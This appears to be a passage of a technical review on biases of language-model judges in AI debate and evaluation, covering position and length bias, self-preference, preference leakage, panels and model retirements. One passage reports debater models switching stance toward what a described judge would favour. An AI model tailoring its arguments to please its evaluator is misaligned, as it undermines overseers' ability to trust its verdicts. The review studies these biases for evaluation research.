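Khan and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy could change greatly when they swapped the two sides of a finished debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge most sensitive to this swap, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive as people. A version of GPT-4 without chat training always chose answer A when they used it to rate speeches.

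The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident whenever the order changed its verdict. It was less confident on average in those cases, but they reported that in 25% of cases it reversed its decision while remaining more than 98% confident. A developer therefore can't find all the order-dependent verdicts just by looking for low confidence.

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every transcript in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to average accuracy, and they think randomising the order is enough. Their judges still had position bias, and more of it in debate than in consultancy or direct answering. They measured the bias by numbering the two answers 1 and 2 in the order shown and averaging the numbers of the chosen answers. An unbiased judge would average 1.5. The biased judge in the invented example, which picks the first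 side 62% of the time, would average 1.38.

A footnote in Kenton and colleagues' paper explains much of the disagreement. When Khan and colleagues judged debates in only one order, they always put the correct answer first. The biased judge in the example would score 87% instead of 75% with this order, so judging the reverse order as well is essential. Kenton and colleagues had already shuffled the answers, so the expected score is 75% whether they judge each debate in one order or both.

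Randomising the order therefore stops position bias from favouring correct or wrong answers overall, but it doesn't improve any single verdict. In the example, position would still decide 30 of the 100 debates, and nobody could tell which. Judging the same transcript in both orders identifies those 30. If a supervisor sets them aside for further checking, the judge is right on 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%.

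Judging each debate in both orders also makes the accuracy estimate more precise. With 100 debates judged once each in random order, the 75% estimate has a standard error of 4.3 points. Judging each debate in both orders reduces the error to 3.4 points, while using the same number of verdicts to judge 200 different debates once each would reduce it to 3.1. Kenton and colleagues' procedure is therefore better for researchers who only want an average and can generate debates cheaply. Khan and colleagues' procedure is better when debates cost much more than verdicts, or when individual verdicts matter, as they do when a developer uses them as rewards in training.

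The two groups also used different procedures for judging in both orders. Khan and colleagues kept the speeches and changed only their presentation. Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the reverse order, so any change of verdict might have come from the new speeches. Only the first procedure isolates the effect of order on a particular transcript.

Neither works for sequential debates, because swapping the speeches would put a reply before the argument it answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran 290 sequential debates for each of six pairs of models, alternating which model opened. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. The model judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates had also tended to favor the second speaker.

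Carro and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in the judge. But the second speaker answers one more speech than the first, and might win some debates with better arguments. Whatever the cause, the effect is compatible with Kenton and colleagues' finding that sequential and simultaneous debates led to similar accuracy. If the correct side speaks second half the time, speaking last helps the correct side as often as the incorrect side.

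### Length in debates

Khan and colleagues noticed length bias when they tried to improve their debaters. One method had a model criticise a draft speech and then rewrite it. The rewritten speeches won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved.

Khan and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament on 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, longer speeches earned clearly higher Elo ratings. The researchers treat this as bias, but a longer speech has room for more quotations from the story, which the judge cannot see, so the judge may be right to find it more convincing. Because content changed along with length, the result is an upper limit on the bias. Padding speeches with repetition would have isolated the effect of length better.

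To remedy this, they asked for 100-word speeches and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. This works in debate because researchers control both debaters. They could handle style the same way, by requiring plain text from both. When two copies of one model debate under the same instructions, their speeches will probably look alike anyway, so Soumik's style scores matter less there than in a comparison between different companies' models. The style scores would matter again in training, where a debater could learn to use whatever formatting the judge favors.

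### The judge's own opinion

A judge that already has an opinion isn't necessarily wrong to keep it after a debate. The rule for combining an opinion with new evidence is:

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the evidence

A judge can weigh the arguments properly and still pick the wrong answer because of its prior belief. If it gives the correct one of two answers a 10% chance before the debate, the odds are 1 to 9. If the arguments justify multiplying those odds by four, they become 4 to 9, or a chance of about 31%, so the judge still picks the other answer. The judge is biased in how it reads the debate only if its opinion moves less than the arguments justify.

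Researchers can check whether the opinion was right when a question has a known answer. Carro and colleagues' 2025 study instead used 145 questions without ground truth, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist learns that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to continue the work. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash argued both sides in every pairing. The judge, again the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective.

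The researchers could not measure accuracy, so they counted how often the judge chose the same stance on a question, regardless of who defended it. Even a judge choosing at random would favour one stance slightly on most questions, especially with few judgments per question, so the table also gives the figure expected by chance.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the more common stance | Expected from coin flips |
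|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

The judge was much more consistent than chance in debates and moderately more consistent than chance in consultancies. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions, because changing the debaters made little difference.

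This is plausible, but the researchers measured only the debaters' beliefs and never asked the judge for its opinion before a debate. Another explanation is that one stance was easier to defend. Even a judge with no opinion would be consistent on a question where one side always had the better case. Some of the questions are not very balanced, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. The researchers also started with 300 questions and dropped any where rewording changed a debater's answer, which probably removed many of the most evenly balanced ones.

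The same gap affects the study's main finding, that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. All four debaters had higher Elo ratings on the side they had favoured beforehand. They may argue better for views they already hold, but the ratings could also reflect the judge's own opinions. Models trained on similar text are likely to share opinions, and a judge that tended to agree with the debaters' prior views would favour those stances regardless of who defended them.

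Another result suggests that the judge's verdicts depended on more than the quality of the speeches. A separate model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments that each debater had made for and against its own belief, and rated those against it as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Yet debaters won less often when arguing against their belief. Either the judge's opinion outweighed these qualities, or the favoured stance had sounder reasons behind it that ratings of clarity and relevance don't measure.

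To test directly whether arguments or prior beliefs decide the verdicts, researchers could first ask several judges for their opinions, then give the same transcripts to judges that disagree. If those judges then agreed, the arguments probably decided their verdicts, but if each kept its original opinion, prior belief probably decided them.

A judge's opinions can also influence which side a debater chooses. Before some of the debates and consultancies, the researchers let a model pick its stance after describing the judge as someone likely to disagree with it, for example a vindictive person who approves of vigilante justice. The models switched far more often to the stance the judge would presumably favour than they did without a description (p < 0.0001). The actual judge had no such personality, so the experiment doesn't show whether switching helps debaters win. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini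 2.0 Flash switched even more often in open consultancy than in debate. Open consultancy has no opponent to argue against the judge's opinion, so the judge would hear only the side it already favoured.

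## Preference for the judge's own model family, and panels of mixed judges

A judge and a debater are especially likely to share opinions when they are the same model or come from the same developer. They may also share a writing style and make the same mistakes. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text by its own model or model family more than the quality of the text warrants. It matters because companies' strongest models are often used to judge comparisons in which they are also being evaluated.

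### What can look like self-preference

A judge that often picks its own model's answers isn't necessarily biased, because that model may have written the better answers. The judge may also share an answer's mistake. For example, a model that has learned a false date will give it in its own answers and, when judging, accept it in any model's answers. Finally, a different model trained on text from the judge's model may write like the judge, which may then favor it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

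Suppose model A judges 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has one answer by A and one by model B, and exactly one of them is correct. The table shows invented results for two sets of such pairs.

| | Set 1, A correct | Set 1, B correct | Set 2, A correct | Set 2, B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A's answer | 60 | 5 | 45 | 20 |
| Judge picks B's answer | 15 | 20 | 5 | 30 |

The judge picks the answer from its own model, A, 65 times in each set. In set 1, it is wrong on 20% of the pairs whichever model is right, so it doesn't favour A. In set 2, it does favour A, picking A's wrong answer on 40% of the pairs where B is right but B's wrong answer on only 10% of the pairs where A is right. Researchers can detect this difference only if they know which answers are right. If they don't, they can use pairs of equally good answers, on which an unbiased judge should pick each model about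 half the time.

Comparing the judge's choices with ground truth still doesn't separate self-preference from shared mistakes. The judge in set 2 may have picked A's 20 wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes. One could test this by having another model reword those answers and checking whether the judge accepts them as often. The difference matters because disguising the author's style might reduce self-preference but wouldn't correct shared mistakes.

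On tasks with known answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models favour their own answers more, mostly when those answers are correct. This is only limited evidence against bias, because a model that is right on 90% of the pairs and always picks its own answer would be justified 90% of the time without reading either answer. The better measure of bias is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong.

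### Whether models recognise their own text

The early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles. Each model then read pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and had to pick the better one and, separately, the one it had written. The prompts didn't say who had written each summary. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

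All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when compared with summaries by people. For any two of the models, each model's average confidence in its own summaries, added together, came to more than 1. If both had judged quality by the same standard, the two figures would have added up to 1. This comparison can detect a difference in standards without human labels, but it doesn't show that either model was responding to authorship. The Llama 2 result is weak because the model reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

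Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles was enough to raise accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

The researchers suspect that recognition causes the preference, but they don't claim to have proved it. Training a model to pick its own text from a pair might teach it to pick that text whatever the question. Another experiment, which used false labels of authorship, gave mixed support. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summaries labelled as their own on one set of articles, but the labels had no clear effect on the other.

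### Twenty models and answers of equal quality

In April 2026, Yang, Hu and colleagues published a much larger test, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions and judge one another's answers. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored them all from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

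Each judge saw every pair in both orders:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − baseline

The baseline comes from pairs of answers written by two other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. It is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the target in both orders. This baseline is needed because even an unbiased judge sometimes changes its verdict when the order changes, so it picks its own answer twice in fewer than half of the pairs. The last column below is the share of 100 pairs with scores at least 2.5 points apart in which the judge found the better answer.

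| Judge | Own answer, both orders | Baseline | Bias | Better answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 0.226 | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | 0.090 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | 0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. So a developer can't assume that a judge will favour its own answers.

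Yang and colleagues' results support the claim that stronger models are not less biased, but not their claim that greater capability often goes with larger bias. Across the 20 models, the correlation between bias and how often a model found the better answer is about 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small. Two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, found the better answer only 55% and 51% of the time. Trouble with the required single-letter reply seems a likelier explanation than an inability to tell good answers from bad.

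Earlier evidence also suggests that reasoning doesn't eliminate judges' bias toward their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the win rates that judges give their own answers with the win rates those answers get from trusted "gold" judgments. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models overrated their own answers, and their bias was not consistently smaller than that of an ordinary model of the same size.

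It is less clear that Yang and colleagues measured self-preference. Their baseline can't remove preferences for length or style, though they expect it to. Either of the two other models' answers may be the target, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it likes. A judge that likes long answers would therefore look self-preferring if it writes long ones, and biased against itself if its answers are shorter than it likes. The latter may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Yang and colleagues suggest instead that Claude over-corrects.

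The standard of equal quality is also rough, though the pairs are still useful. When the two reference judges scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. On deliberately difficult cases, the equal or unequal labels matched the majority of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

To reduce this bias, Yang and colleagues had four of the self-favouring judges compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five comparisons decided the verdict. Bias fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three must have been below 20%. Asking judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

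### Judges of image captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that can read images. Twelve models each wrote captions for 4,500 photographs, and every model scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. This produced about 1.3 million scores.

The researchers put the average scores in a grid with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. They first rescaled every column to the same mean and spread, to make harsh and lenient judges comparable. Then they rescaled every row in the same way, to make good and bad writers comparable. The diagonal, where a model judges its own captions, then shows how many standard deviations higher the model rates them than the other judges do.

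All 12 values were positive, both with and without reference captions. If the sign of each were a coin flip, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With references, the values ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The value can't go much above 3.3 with 12 judges, so InternVL was almost alone in scoring its captions so highly. But a value can be large even when the difference in points is small, if the other judges agree closely.

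One of their examples could easily be a shared mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood in a photograph as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. As a judge, it gave this caption full marks, although it gave its own captions 76% on average. Most other judges marked the caption below their usual scores. If Gemini consistently mistakes the wood for beehives, it would presumably give full marks to any caption that mentioned them, whichever model wrote it.

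Some preferences extended to related models. When four models built on Alibaba's Qwen judged one another, the judge favoured the other model in 9 of the 12 pairings. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, which inherited some of its components or training data. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other despite belonging to different families. Outsiders cannot check whether shared training data explains the preferences involving companies' closed models.

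### Training on the judge's outputs

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. Li and colleagues tested how this affects later judging. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the trained copies.

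The leakage score compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess with the corresponding excess Gemini gives its own student. Because both judges read the same answers, a student that is simply better gains equally with both. However, the score can't show which judge is biased.

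The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%, respectively. For GPT-4o and Llama, they were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread. But every large score involves Gemini, so the data could also mean only that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and Gemini's differ.

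The next table uses GPT, Gemini and Mistral students to show how leakage varied with the judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation of the data's writer to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series as judge | 2.8% |

Switching to another judge from the same company therefore removed much, but not all, of the leakage. The older judges were also weaker, which may partly explain their low score.

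Leakage also depends on how the student learns. Training it only on the large models' preferences between pairs of answers gave a leakage score of 5.2%, and putting a few of their answers in its prompt produced no leakage. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming, so it is probably a smaller problem for a debate about a mathematical answer than for a contest between chatbots.

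The judges could not reliably pick out their students' text when asked. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the text did have recognisable traits. The judges favoured their students' text without being able to identify its source, which counts against the idea that a judge must recognise a text as its own before it can favour it. Style seems to explain much of the preference. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

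Hiding the names of the competing models therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Li and colleagues had more success with a correction based on a separate set of examples, which cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. But a developer has to suspect leakage before correcting it, and most companies don't publish their models' training data.

### How shared mistakes affect the scores

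Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether judges favour any model that makes the same mistakes as they do, whoever built it. To measure this, they adapted Cohen's kappa so that it doesn't rise just because two models are both accurate. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, they set:

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

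The second term is there because two models that are both wrong may choose different wrong options. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options, so it also reflects their confidence.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 12, choosing the same wrong option on 9 of those 12. Their observed agreement is 0.81, and their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The similarity is then (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. A similarity of zero would mean that the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply.

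Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine open-weight judges then marked the free-text answers as correct or wrong without an answer key.

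Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though on the multiple-choice version Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Accuracy explains some of this correlation, since a capable judge shares fewer mistakes with a poor model. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for all nine judges.

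Goel and colleagues call the effect affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. The analogy may mislead, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows. If it shares a model's false belief, it will accept the wrong answer even if it is impartial. This simpler explanation fits their results at least as well as favoritism does. They also report that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, switching to a judge from another company will help less than it used to.

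### Family preference in debates

Self-preference can't favour either side when two copies of the same model debate each other, as in most of the debates covered so far. It could matter when different models debate. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 debaters lower than expected, and conjectured that the judges might prefer their own family. GPT-3.5 may simply have argued badly, so this is only a hint of self-preference. Researchers could use Li and colleagues' design to compare GPT and Gemini judges on the same transcripts. If the GPT judges rated GPT-3.5 higher, the two families' preferences would differ.

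A judge that has to accept or reject a single model's answer could also accept answers from its own model family too readily. Elasky and colleagues took all their judges from the debaters' families, so this bias may explain some of the over-endorsement they found.

Shared mistakes can lead to wrong verdicts even when both debaters are the same model. If the judge and the debaters have learned the same falsehood, the debater defending the truth may not argue well for it, and the judge starts out favoring the wrong answer.

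### What a majority vote can add

A panel reduces mistakes only if its members make different ones. Suppose three judges are each right on a share p of two-option questions and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

majority accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (34.3% when all three are right, plus 44.1% when exactly two are). If all three always give the same verdict, the majority is right 70% of the time, and the extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

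Those aren't the limits. On 100 questions, the three judges cast 90 wrong votes between them, and a wrong majority needs two wrong votes.

| How the 90 wrong votes fall | Majority right |
|---|---|
| Never two on the same question | 100% |
| Independently | 78.4% |
| Three on each of 30 questions | 70% |
| Two on each of 45 questions | 55% |

A panel can thus be worse than any of its members. Even when the judges' mistakes are independent, a panel can be worse than its best member if the others are much less accurate. For example, if one judge is 90% accurate and two are 60% accurate, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. A developer with one judge that is much better than the rest should probably use it alone, or give its vote more weight.

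The case for mixed panels goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also showed less bias towards its members' own models. The comparison used 2024 models, so three small models may not beat the best judge now.

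A majority vote only partly limits self-preference in a three-judge panel. If two judges are each 70% accurate and err independently, they disagree on 42% of two-option questions, and the third judge decides. A third judge that always backed its own family would decide all of those questions in the family's favour. Averaging the judges' scores is somewhat safer, because it cuts the extra score one judge gives its own family to a third. Developers could also exclude any judge related to the model under test, but then different panels would score different models, making the scores harder to compare.

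Koyama and colleagues built a weighted panel of five caption judges that needs no reference captions. It greatly reduced the excess for all five members' captions, for example from 3.03 to 0.34 for InternVL. The panel agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone, with rank correlations of 0.564 against 0.561 on one benchmark and 0.590 against 0.615 on another. The researchers fitted the weights to thousands of human ratings, so these results don't show what a plain average would achieve.

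A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members share. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to score the diagnoses that ten models had made from 300 patient records. The three judges agreed closely with one another and fairly well with panels of doctors, but were consistently stricter than the doctors. The researchers used 300 scores from the doctors to recalibrate the panel of models. Model judges often have the opposite bias and approve answers they should reject, which is why Jain and colleagues replaced the majority vote with a minority veto.

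### Judges that discuss and judges that review

Judges can also read one another's reasons instead of voting. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. In one, a judge gives a verdict, a critic argues against it, and the judge may revise it, for up to three rounds. The critic's instructions encourage it to disagree. In the other, a "meta-judge" reads the separate verdicts of two to four judges and either selects the best one or writes its own.

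The researchers changed the prompt in four ways and counted how many final verdicts stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one answer, claimed that most people preferred one answer, or told the judge to reason through the task first. They use the term "bandwagon bias" for sensitivity to the claim about what most people preferred. The table gives the share of unchanged verdicts for GPT-4o-mini on 480 pairs from MT-Bench.

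| Procedure | Order | Length | Majority claim | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 79.3% | 71.6% | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| After one round with a critic | 66.7% | 63.7% | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| After three rounds | 64.8% | 59.8% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Selects from four verdicts | 82.3% | 72.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Writes its own after reading four | 81.9% | 76.2% | 77.7% | 83.7% |

The critic here was another copy of GPT-4o-mini. The pattern was similar with other judges and critics, including the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Stability fell on all four tests in the first round and mostly didn't recover. Meta-judges stayed close to a single judge overall, and larger pools made them more stable when the order changed.

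Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies all four biases. But they counted changed verdicts regardless of direction, so the judges may have become less consistent rather than more biased.

The critic seems to cause part of this sensitivity to answer order. In another experiment, the researchers altered the critic so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. GPT-4o-mini then kept 81.7% of its verdicts after one round when the order changed, and 83.1% after three, slightly more than it did alone. An ordinary critic may attack a different answer when the order changes, and so change the judge's verdict. Using the same altered model in a meta-judge's pool made little difference.

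Ma and colleagues did not test self-preference, so it isn't known whether one judge's reasons lead the other judges to favour its model family. Collecting each judge's verdict before it reads the others' reasons avoids that risk and lets a developer measure how often the judges are wrong on the same cases.

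## API judges, open-weight judges and fine-tuned judges

Researchers can check a published result about a judge only while they can still run that judge, which depends on who holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight judge, but the company keeps the weights of an API judge. A fine-tuned judge can be either kind, because some companies have let customers train their API models.

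| | API judge | Open-weight judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it again years later | Only until the company retires it | Yes, from a saved copy | As for the model it started from |
| Read token probabilities | If the company returns them | Yes | As for the model it started from |
| Set the temperature | If the company allows it | Yes | As for the model it started from |
| Inspect or retrain it | No inspection, and retraining only if the company offers it | Yes | As for the model it started from |
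| Pay for many verdicts | A price per token | Hardware and running time | Training first, then either of these |

### Versions and aliases

A paper that names its judge only as "GPT-4-Turbo" doesn't identify the exact model, because OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo as a series of dated versions, or snapshots: gpt-4-1106-preview, then gpt-4-0125-preview, then gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. An alias is a name that points to a snapshot, and OpenAI can redirect it to a different one. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, gpt-4-turbo-preview pointed to gpt-4-0125-preview, and gpt-4-turbo pointed to gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09.

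Calling a judge by an alias makes comparisons over time risky, because the alias can move to a different snapshot. Suppose a developer's judge accepts 80% of one model's answers in March and 74% of the next model's answers in June. If the alias moved to a stricter snapshot in between, the new model may be no worse than the old one. Judging some of the March answers again in June would reveal the change.

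A model name without a date may still refer to one fixed version. Anthropic used claude-opus-4-5 as a second name for claude-opus-4-5-20251101, but it lists Claude Opus 4.6 only under an undated name.

### Retired judges

Most of the API judges in the debate studies are gone or going. The table combines OpenAI's dates with those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Judge | Debate study | End of access |
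|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Khan and colleagues | 21 July 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Carro and colleagues, 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Khan and colleagues | 26 March 2026 (two versions), 23 October 2026 (one) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues | 28 September and 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Rahman and colleagues | By 14 January 2027 |
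| Claude Opus 4.5 | Elasky and colleagues | 22 January 2027 |

The autumn 2026 shutdown dates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo are the scheduled ones. Both models presumably shut down on time, since OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns by November. One GPT-4-Turbo snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, was listed with shutdown dates in both March and October, but a developer commenting on OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* reported that it had already stopped working.

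Khan and colleagues used four model judges, but people outside the companies can now repeat the experiment with only one of them, the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B. Researchers can give the old transcripts to a current model, but if debate then helps less than it did in 2024, they won't know whether the original result was a fluke or the new judge behaves differently.

The recommended replacements are a particular problem for research on weak judges. OpenAI suggests replacing GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic suggests replacing Claude 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. These are upgrades for a developer grading chatbots, but repeating the work of Kenton and colleagues with a much stronger judge would remove the capability gap they were studying. Small open-weight models are a better choice for such experiments because they will stay as weak as they are now.

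Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and gave exactly that for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced GPT-4o's retirement only three months ahead. Peer review can easily take longer than either notice period. Researchers who learn that their judge is about to retire should run it and its likely successor on the same few hundred transcripts, so that later readers can see how the two differ.

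A retired model isn't always deleted. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again someday. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after it shuts a model down. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they manage, so a study should name the platform as well as the model.

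### Sampling and probabilities

Evaluators now have less control over an API judge's randomness. Many researchers have run judges at or near temperature 0 (Soumik chose 0.1 because 0 occasionally produced degenerate output). But Claude 4.7 and later models accept only the default temperature. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting at all, nor top_k and top_p, which restrict sampling to the likelier tokens. Norman and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0, so anyone repeating their test would need an older version of the API. With a newer Claude judge, the main remedy for random changes in the verdict is to ask several times and take the majority, which multiplies the cost.

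Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. LayerLens, an evaluation company, attributes the remaining variation to batching, reduced numerical precision and differences in infrastructure. (It also describes Yagubyan's judges as close to random, an exaggeration given their average flip rate of 13.6%.)

Batching means a server processes several customers' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Such a difference changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied. But if the judge reasons in writing, one different word near the start can lead to a different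 verdict.

The company also decides whether to return token probabilities. Without them, a researcher has to estimate the judge's probability by repeating the question. If the judge picks answer A 75% of the time, the standard error after n runs is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / n)

Reducing this to five percentage points takes 75 runs, whereas a judge that answers immediately and returns its probabilities needs only one. The advantage shrinks when the judge reasons first, because the probability then applies only to the reasoning it wrote in that run. In another run, the judge might reason differently and be nearly certain that the other side is right.

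### Refusals

An API judge sometimes gives no verdict, either because its training leads it to refuse or because the company's filter blocks the request. Refusals are probably more common on some topics than others. If a judge refuses debates about weapons or self-harm, the results will lack cases that safety researchers especially want judged.

Suppose a judge refuses 50 of 1,000 debates and is right on 760 of the other 950. Its accuracy is 80% if the researcher drops the refusals and 76% if they count as failures. If it had judged all 50 correctly, its accuracy would have been 81%. Readers can work out this range only if the study reports the number of refusals. Open-weight judges can refuse too, but the evaluator can retrain them to refuse less often and can run them without a company's filter.

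### What fixed weights guarantee

A saved copy of an open-weight judge may give different verdicts later even though its weights haven't changed, because the verdicts don't depend only on the weights.

Two evaluators who both report using Llama 3.3 70B as a judge can have run different models, and one cause is numerical precision. The model has about 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits reduces this to 35 gigabytes and allows cheaper hardware, but it changes nearly every parameter slightly.

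The serving software, which loads the model and handles requests, can also affect a judge's results. Programs differ in the order in which they do arithmetic and in their default settings. For instance, a low default limit on output length can cut a judge off before it gives its verdict.

The prompt template also matters. Chat models are trained on text with special markers that separate instructions, questions and replies, and the software must use a template to add these markers to each prompt. With the wrong template, the judge gets input in a format it wasn't trained on. Some templates also insert the current date, so the full prompt changes daily even if the evaluator changes nothing.

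*Rating Roulette* (2025) defines a judge's self-reliability as its agreement with itself over several runs with the same prompt and settings. An evaluator running an open-weight judge can also fix the hardware, software and batch size. With an API judge, the provider controls these, so the measured self-reliability depends on both the model and the service, and could change if the provider upgrades its servers.

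Many evaluators use open-weight models through a hosting company, as Soumik did with Llama 3.3 70B on Google Cloud. The host then controls the precision and the software, much as an API provider does. But if the host drops the model, the evaluator can run it elsewhere.

### Training a judge

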